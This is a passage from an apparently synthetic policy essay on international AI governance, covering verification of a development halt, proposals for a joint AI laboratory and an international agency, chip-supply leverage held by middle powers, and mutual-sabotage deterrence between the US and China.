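Whistleblowers, interviews and spies could help almost at once, and they can uncover violations that no device would notice. A secret project needs engineers, builders and suppliers, and any of them might talk. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors. If each had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would do so is

1 − 0.99²⁸⁷ ≈ 94%.

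With a team of 30, the chance of a leak would be only 26%. In reality, each person's chance of leaking is not independent of the others', since a government can choose loyal people and watch them. AI is also taking over more of the research, so future projects may need fewer people. Still, a state that wants to tamper with monitoring devices needs people to do that, and any of them could leak too.

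To make reporting easier, Baker and colleagues suggest regular private meetings between staff and inspectors, along with rewards and anonymity. Inspectors could limit their questions to possible violations, so employees don't have to reveal trade secrets. Spying doesn't need the other state's permission, but it is more hostile, and a government may be unable to show its evidence to others without revealing its source. Even so, the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies.

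### Inspection against secrecy

An inspector who can see enough to confirm that a state is complying can often see things that the state has good reason to hide. Harack and colleagues give two examples. Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations inspectors partly because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned to attack his regime. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors partly because inspectors would have had to examine the trade secrets of ordinary biotechnology firms.

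AI has both problems, because military and commercial work are closely mixed and a data centre's most valuable contents fit on a few disks. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) suggests that inspectors may need access to code as well as to buildings. Harack (2026) is more hopeful, arguing in *AI Verification* that new tools could make AI rules credible without forcing states or firms to reveal their secrets.

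Those tools are mostly not ready, so an early agreement would have to rely on the most intrusive methods. Scher and Thiergart accept this and argue that physical access can often make up for missing technology. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues would likewise start by giving inspectors continuous access to the chips, then reduce the number of inspections as reliable devices became available. Governments that want an agreement within a year or two therefore have to accept more intrusion than those that can wait.

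Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot reliably check rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. If that effort began in January 2027, it would end in January 2032, a month after a treaty negotiated at the pace of the test ban would take effect. To keep verification tools from delaying such a treaty, governments would have to start building them before agreeing on the text.

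### Do imperfect checks give false confidence?

Arms control has never had perfect checks. US Secretary of State George Shultz testified in 1988 that there was "no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification" of the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, but he considered its successive layers of checks effective. An AI treaty could also rely on several layers. Three independent methods that each caught 30% of violations would together catch 1 − 0.7³, or 66%, about twice the detection rate needed to deter cheating in the low-risk game between two states.

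The opposite worry is that inspections could reassure states while banned training continues at undeclared sites. Nuclear inspections failed in this way in Iraq. Until the Gulf War of 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly visited the country's declared nuclear sites and found nothing wrong, while Iraq was secretly trying to make a bomb. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that a system that cannot find hidden chips monitors only the computing that states choose to show.

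The danger of a missed violation depends on what the violator could build. A single training run just above the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model far weaker than those already on sale. A hidden cluster would need 14.5 million chip-days to match the training compute of Grok 4, which is about 500 times the cap. Finishing within a year would take about 40,000 chips, which would cost over $1 billion and draw some 40 megawatts. Satellites would probably find such a site unless the state took great trouble to hide it. For now, a monitor could miss many small violations and still have a good chance of catching the most dangerous ones.

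This margin would not last. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold a year, 10,000 chips, the smallest cluster that satellites reliably find, could do the same job after about 15 months. Spreading training over many small sites would also make the chips harder to find, and a violator could save most of the compute by improving an existing model instead of training a new one. Scher and Thiergart accept that agreements may eventually have to cover work done after the main training run, which is harder to tell apart from ordinary use.

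Baker and colleagues doubt that any monitoring system could hold back a given level of AI ability indefinitely. They see monitoring as a way to gain time to understand new models and prepare defences before others can build similar models. Today's checks are probably good enough to support a cap for a year or two if governments register existing chips quickly. A government that expected them to enforce a halt for decades would have false confidence.

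## Alternatives to a US-China halt: a joint project, a coalition of smaller powers, and deterrence

Governments that cannot agree to halt AI development, or doubt they could enforce a halt for long, have other options. They could create an international agency to regulate AI, or a joint laboratory to build it. States without frontier laboratories could use their position in the chip industry to press for limits. Or the United States and China could each threaten to disable the other's AI projects if they came close to superintelligence.

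### What an international agency could do

Some advocates want an "IAEA for AI" and others a "CERN for AI", but the two would do quite different work. The IAEA inspects nuclear sites, while CERN is a physics laboratory near Geneva, which European states founded to build machines that none of them could afford alone. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, separate such functions and divide them among four possible bodies:

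| Body | Work | Existing model | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Summarise the evidence on risks and benefits | The UN's climate panel | Politics, and a lack of research |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards and perhaps inspect | The IAEA and the UN's civil aviation agency | Standards lag behind the technology, and states may not join |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Build or buy advanced AI and share access to it | Gavi, which buys vaccines for poor countries | Sharing could spread dangerous abilities |
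| AI Safety Project | Research how to make AI safe | CERN | Companies may withhold their models |

The UN's scientific panel already does much of what the commission would do. A body that only set standards could also start quickly, because it would need no treaty. The leaders of seven rich countries created the Financial Action Task Force in July 1989, and it issued forty recommendations against money laundering nine months later. At that pace, a group that governments set up in January 2027 could publish its first AI standards that October. Many states outside the task force follow its standards because they think doing so is in their own interest.

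Britain might start such a group when it leads the G20 in 2027. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can use the presidency to pursue global guardrails against loss of control, but that it needs US and Chinese support, and the US government does not want the G20 to govern AI.

Inspections take longer to agree on. Ho and colleagues suggest giving AI or computing power only to states that take part. Members could also refuse to import AI from countries the organisation has not certified, much as states close their airspace to flights from countries that fail aviation standards. But if the United States stayed out, members would cut themselves off from the best models.

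### One laboratory for the world

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose a consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would forbid everyone else to train models above a suggested compute limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, and would deny AI chips to countries that stayed out. The consortium would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, redesign them until it could prove them safe, and only then slowly build stronger ones.

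With no legal competitors, the laboratory would have little reason to hurry. It could also study powerful models directly, which researchers could not do under a complete halt.

Some proposals would limit the joint laboratory too. Scholefield and colleagues describe a draft by Tolga Bilge that would allow only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory to train models above 10²³ FLOP, and would cap the laboratory's own training runs at 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Its largest run could use 250 times as much compute as anyone else's, but only a twentieth of what xAI used for Grok 4.

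MAGIC's starting point is out of date because anyone can now download models far stronger than GPT-4, and a moratorium cannot remove the copies people already have. The compute limit would also have to keep falling as algorithms improved. Estimates cited by Ho and colleagues imply that a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP set in October 2023 would have to fall to 10²² by October 2027 to keep blocking the same abilities.

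Earlier international bodies took at least three years to set up:

| Body | Proposed | Agreement in force | Time taken | Same pace from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat (communications satellites) | July 1961 | August 1964 | 3 years 1 month | February 2030 |
| IAEA | December 1953 | July 1957 | 3 years 8 months | September 2030 |
| CERN | June 1950 | September 1954 | 4 years 4 months | May 2031 |
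| ITER (nuclear fusion) | November 1985 | October 2007 | 21 years 11 months | December 2048 |

CERN needed almost three more years to start its first accelerator. An AI laboratory could rent existing data centres, so it would probably start work sooner after the agreement. The United States, China and Russia already share a laboratory in ITER, but none of them expected fusion to bring a quick military or commercial victory.

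Hausenloy and colleagues leave aside whether their plan is politically feasible. They imagine the United States and a few other countries first imposing moratoriums at home and then turning them into a treaty. The American government would have to stop its own companies before it knew whether China would join.

### Secrets, benefits and power

CERN is a misleading model for a laboratory like MAGIC, because its founding convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results. MAGIC would keep its computers off the internet, let each group of scientists see only part of the work and threaten leakers with prison. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that the US military kept the Manhattan Project secret even though about 130,000 people worked on it. But the Soviet Union found out about it. Klaus Fuchs, who gave the Soviets details of the bomb's design, had come to Los Alamos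 with the team from Britain, the project's one close foreign partner.

Under MAGIC, every state could therefore join the moratorium, but only a few people could do the research. States with none of their own researchers in the project would have to trust the states that had some.

Britain's experience also shows that promises to share the benefits can be broken. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to continue full atomic collaboration after the war, but Congress ended it with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. MAGIC would first share scientific results, such as new medicines, because giving them to one more country costs almost nothing. Members would later divide the profits from automating work, and they would probably find it much harder to agree on how to do that.

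Sharing the gains could still make a race less attractive. In RAND's model, a country gains 16 by accelerating alone when the runner-up's payoff is 20, but only 10 when that payoff is 50. This works only if the runner-up believes it will receive its share.

In 2025 the research group Forethought suggested the satellite organisation Intelsat as a model for a joint AI project. Votes in Intelsat depended on each country's stake, and the American member started with 61%. The United States might accept such terms for AI, but China probably would not. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and set up a rival organisation.

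A single laboratory would also concentrate power, because whoever controlled it would control the only advanced AI in the world. In *Taking control* (2023), Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil propose the same consortium. They promise democratic oversight of dangerous AI but also want closed-off facilities and strict access rules, which would make it hard for citizens to oversee the work. Members could require several governments to approve each large training run. This would make a takeover harder, but it would also let one government block all the work. Members could at least give inspections to a separate agency, so that the laboratory does not certify its own models.

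Rivals could start with joint research on technology for verifying AI. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests that even a government building AGI in a national project could cooperate with others on this research, because every country gains when the same tools are widely used. It cites the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. The experiment, which the two governments had agreed on only nine months earlier, helped bring a 1974 treaty into force in 1990.

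### What smaller powers control

In June 2026, countries without frontier laboratories learned how much they depend on the US government. Anthropic had given governments and institutions in 15 partner countries access to Mythos, its most advanced model. Less than two weeks later, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign users, and apparently also pressed OpenAI to limit access to its newest model. The government later lifted both restrictions (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, 2026). Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match the United States or China alone, but that together they can keep some control over their technology.

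Several of these countries supply things that frontier developers cannot easily do without:

| Place | Source of influence | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | ASML's chipmaking machines | The machines contain American parts |
| Taiwan | TSMC's chip factories | Taiwan relies on American military support |
| South Korea | Memory from SK Hynix and Samsung | The American firm Micron also makes it |
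| Japan | Chipmaking chemicals and equipment | Buyers can stockpile some of them or find other suppliers |
| European Union | 450 million consumers | Europeans would lose the best models |
| Britain | Google DeepMind's headquarters and researchers | The company could move staff abroad |

Together they could refuse to supply chips or machines unless the United States and China accepted inspections or a limit on training. Developers would keep the chips they already had. But if the total computing power in use grows about 2.5-fold a year, as chip sales do, a one-year stop in deliveries would leave developers with

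1 ÷ 2.5 = 40%

of the compute they would otherwise have had. That would slow them considerably without stopping them.

An embargo on new chips would at first hurt the United States more than China, which already does without ASML's best machines and has blocked most of the Nvidia chips it could have bought. A coalition that wanted to slow both countries would also have to stop servicing the older Dutch and Japanese machines in Chinese factories. Otherwise the embargo would mostly help China catch up.

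The coalition could put new rules into effect within about eight months. In January 2023, Japan and the Netherlands agreed with the United States to restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China. Japan's rules took effect that July and the Netherlands' in September. But the United States wanted those restrictions, and a coalition acting without its support might take longer.

### How Washington and Beijing could respond

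The United States could withhold the parts that ASML needs, impose tariffs, cut off access to frontier models again or threaten to withdraw military protection. Taiwan perhaps has the most leverage, but it also has the most to lose by offending Washington.

China has already shown that it can threaten foreign industries by blocking exports. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips. China then blocked exports of the chips that Nexperia finishes in China, and carmakers soon warned that production might stop. The Dutch government suspended its order that November. China also refines most of the world's rare earths, which many high-technology products need.

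Influence of this kind can weaken once a country uses it. In July 2019 Japan tightened controls on exports to South Korea of three chemicals used to make chips and screens. South Korean companies found other suppliers and kept their factories running, and Japan lifted the controls in 2023. Replacing ASML's best machines would take much longer, but an embargo would give both the United States and China a reason to try.

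The United States could also break up the coalition by offering each member a separate deal on tariffs, defence or access to AI. Of the four places that matter most for chips, only the Netherlands and Japan signed the Paris Call, which requires very little of its signatories. Gideon Rachman's Straits Times column *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026) warns that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse.

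Smaller powers might more realistically aim for access to AI and a say in how it is governed. Winter-Levy and colleagues recommend controlling a chokepoint mainly to keep access to AI. They think this influence matters most if AI advances fast and the best models are far ahead of cheap alternatives, because the United States would then have the most reason to keep its models to itself. Suppliers could also ask for prompt incident reports and a role in inspections. Scher and colleagues expect that the American and Chinese council in their draft treaty might later admit states with "specific leverage over AI development". A country could offer to help track chips in return for a vote.

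Some governments would rather pool their money and build a frontier model themselves. A training run of Grok 4's size takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip it would need

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 350 million chip-hours.

At $2 each, these would cost about $700 million. If the final run uses a tenth of all research computing, as Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI in 2024, the total would be about $7 billion. A group of rich countries could afford that, but they would also need the researchers and, for now, American permission to buy the chips. A new competitor could also make the race more dangerous, as it does in most cases of Armstrong and colleagues' model.

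### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argued that states would act to stop a rival from gaining total dominance through ASI. An ASI might invent weapons that defeat a rival's nuclear forces, and the rival could not rely on a promise that nobody would use them. It would therefore be likely to sabotage the project first. If both sides expect this, neither should try to gain dominance through ASI. They call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

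*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) gives fully autonomous AI research as an example of what states should deter. Each government would make known which activities it might respond to, start with mild measures, and move to harsher ones if its rival continued. It would also avoid protecting its own projects so heavily that its rival saw the protection as a drastic escalation.

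A basic version of deterrence could start at once, because it needs no treaty and governments already spy on each other's AI projects and prepare cyberattacks. The more stable version includes inspections, which would take as long to prepare as inspections under a treaty.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) lists seven conditions for deterrence to work. Applied to ASI, they are:

1. Nobody can build ASI without crossing the red line.
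2. The rival can detect when someone crosses it.
3. The rival can explain clearly where the line is.
4. The rival is believed to be able to carry out its threat.
5. It is also believed to be willing to do so.
6. The threatened harm outweighs what a state could gain from ASI.
7. The state's leaders weigh costs and benefits before they act.

### Is it like nuclear deterrence?

MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, under which neither side launches a nuclear attack because the other could still destroy it in return. Tan expresses this in a formula. Let π be the chance that a first strike destroys the rival's weapons, D the damage if it fails and I the fixed cost of striking. A state gains from striking first only if victory is worth more than

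V* = (I + (1 − π)D) ÷ π.

If I is 10 and D is 1,000, V* rises from 1,020 to 9,100 as the strike's chance of success falls from 50% to 10%. Weapons that survive a first strike therefore keep the peace, and so does the prospect of greater damage. Tan finds no such protection in a race to AGI, because a state that waits cannot credibly threaten to retaliate.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not depend on retaliation. A state would disable a rival's dangerous project before it was finished, and the risk of this could deter the rival even if nobody could prove who was responsible. That is a fair answer to Tan, but it requires the state to act on a forecast instead of responding to an attack it knows has happened.

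### Red lines and detection

Wildeford notes in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, which is a nuclear attack. AI research, however, could become autonomous gradually, and MIRI warns that a state could advance in steps too small to justify a rival's attack. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that this gradual shift is already happening, and it is hard to say at what point a rival should have objected.

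Hendrycks and Khoja answer that red lines can be vague. American generals have indicated that they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested where that line is. But autonomous research inside a company's data centres would be harder to notice than a power grid failure.

Critics also disagree with Hendrycks and Khoja about how quickly autonomous research could lead to ASI. David Abecassis of MIRI thinks it could happen within days or weeks, too fast for a response. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections range from months to years.

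Mistakes are likely when few projects are dangerous. Suppose that 5 projects in 100 are, and that spies identify 90% of these but also mistake 10% of the rest for dangerous ones. On average, they would report 4.5 dangerous projects and 9.5 harmless ones, so if a state attacked them all, about two thirds of its attacks would hit harmless projects. Inspections would reduce these errors. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections, but MIRI calls this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

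### Would the threat work?

Suppose ASI is worth 100 to a state, stopping is worth 0 and sabotage costs it C. If sabotage succeeds with probability s, the state does better to stop when

100(1 − s) − Cs < 0,

that is, when s > 100 ÷ (100 + C). If C is 10, sabotage must succeed more than 91% of the time to deter it. If C is 100, the figure is 50%. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that a state loses its programme whether it stops voluntarily or suffers an attack. In that case C is close to zero, and only near-certain sabotage would deter it. A rival could raise C by threatening other targets as well, but MIRI warns that this is much more likely to lead to war.

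Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat would be useful even against a state that carried on, because that state would have to spend money on protection and might choose less dangerous methods. They also argue that huge data centres and fragile chip supplies make AI projects easy to disrupt. MIRI expects sabotage to cause only delays. It notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have affected. A project whose compute grows 2.5-fold a year would make up an 11% loss in under seven weeks and the loss of half its chips in nine months. In two sets of war games that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other, and both kept developing AI, but more slowly.

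*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by one of the RAND critics, argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. It adds that a state could prevent such an attack by reaching superintelligence before it came, which gives both sides a reason to hurry.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to ASI carries a risk of war, and that clear warnings and gradual steps would reduce that risk. They compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Attacks can also strengthen a rival's determination. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein greatly expanded his secret effort to build nuclear weapons.

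The case for sabotage also assumes that ASI would bring dominance. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from an ASI. If leaders believed this, they would have less reason to attack. But a leader who merely feared losing the ability to retaliate might still strike early in a crisis.

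*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes almost the opposite of MAIM. It would make the AI ecosystem more resilient, drawing on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. MAIM depends on AI projects staying vulnerable, while the Rideout strategy aims to make attacks on them less worthwhile. Resilience seems less likely to start a war, but it would also protect a project that was about to lose control of an ASI.

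MIRI would keep deterrence but draw the red line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Rivals could see either of these more easily than a change in how a company does research, and would have more time to respond. However, the threat would then enforce something close to a halt, so companies would have to give up some of the benefits of advanced AI.
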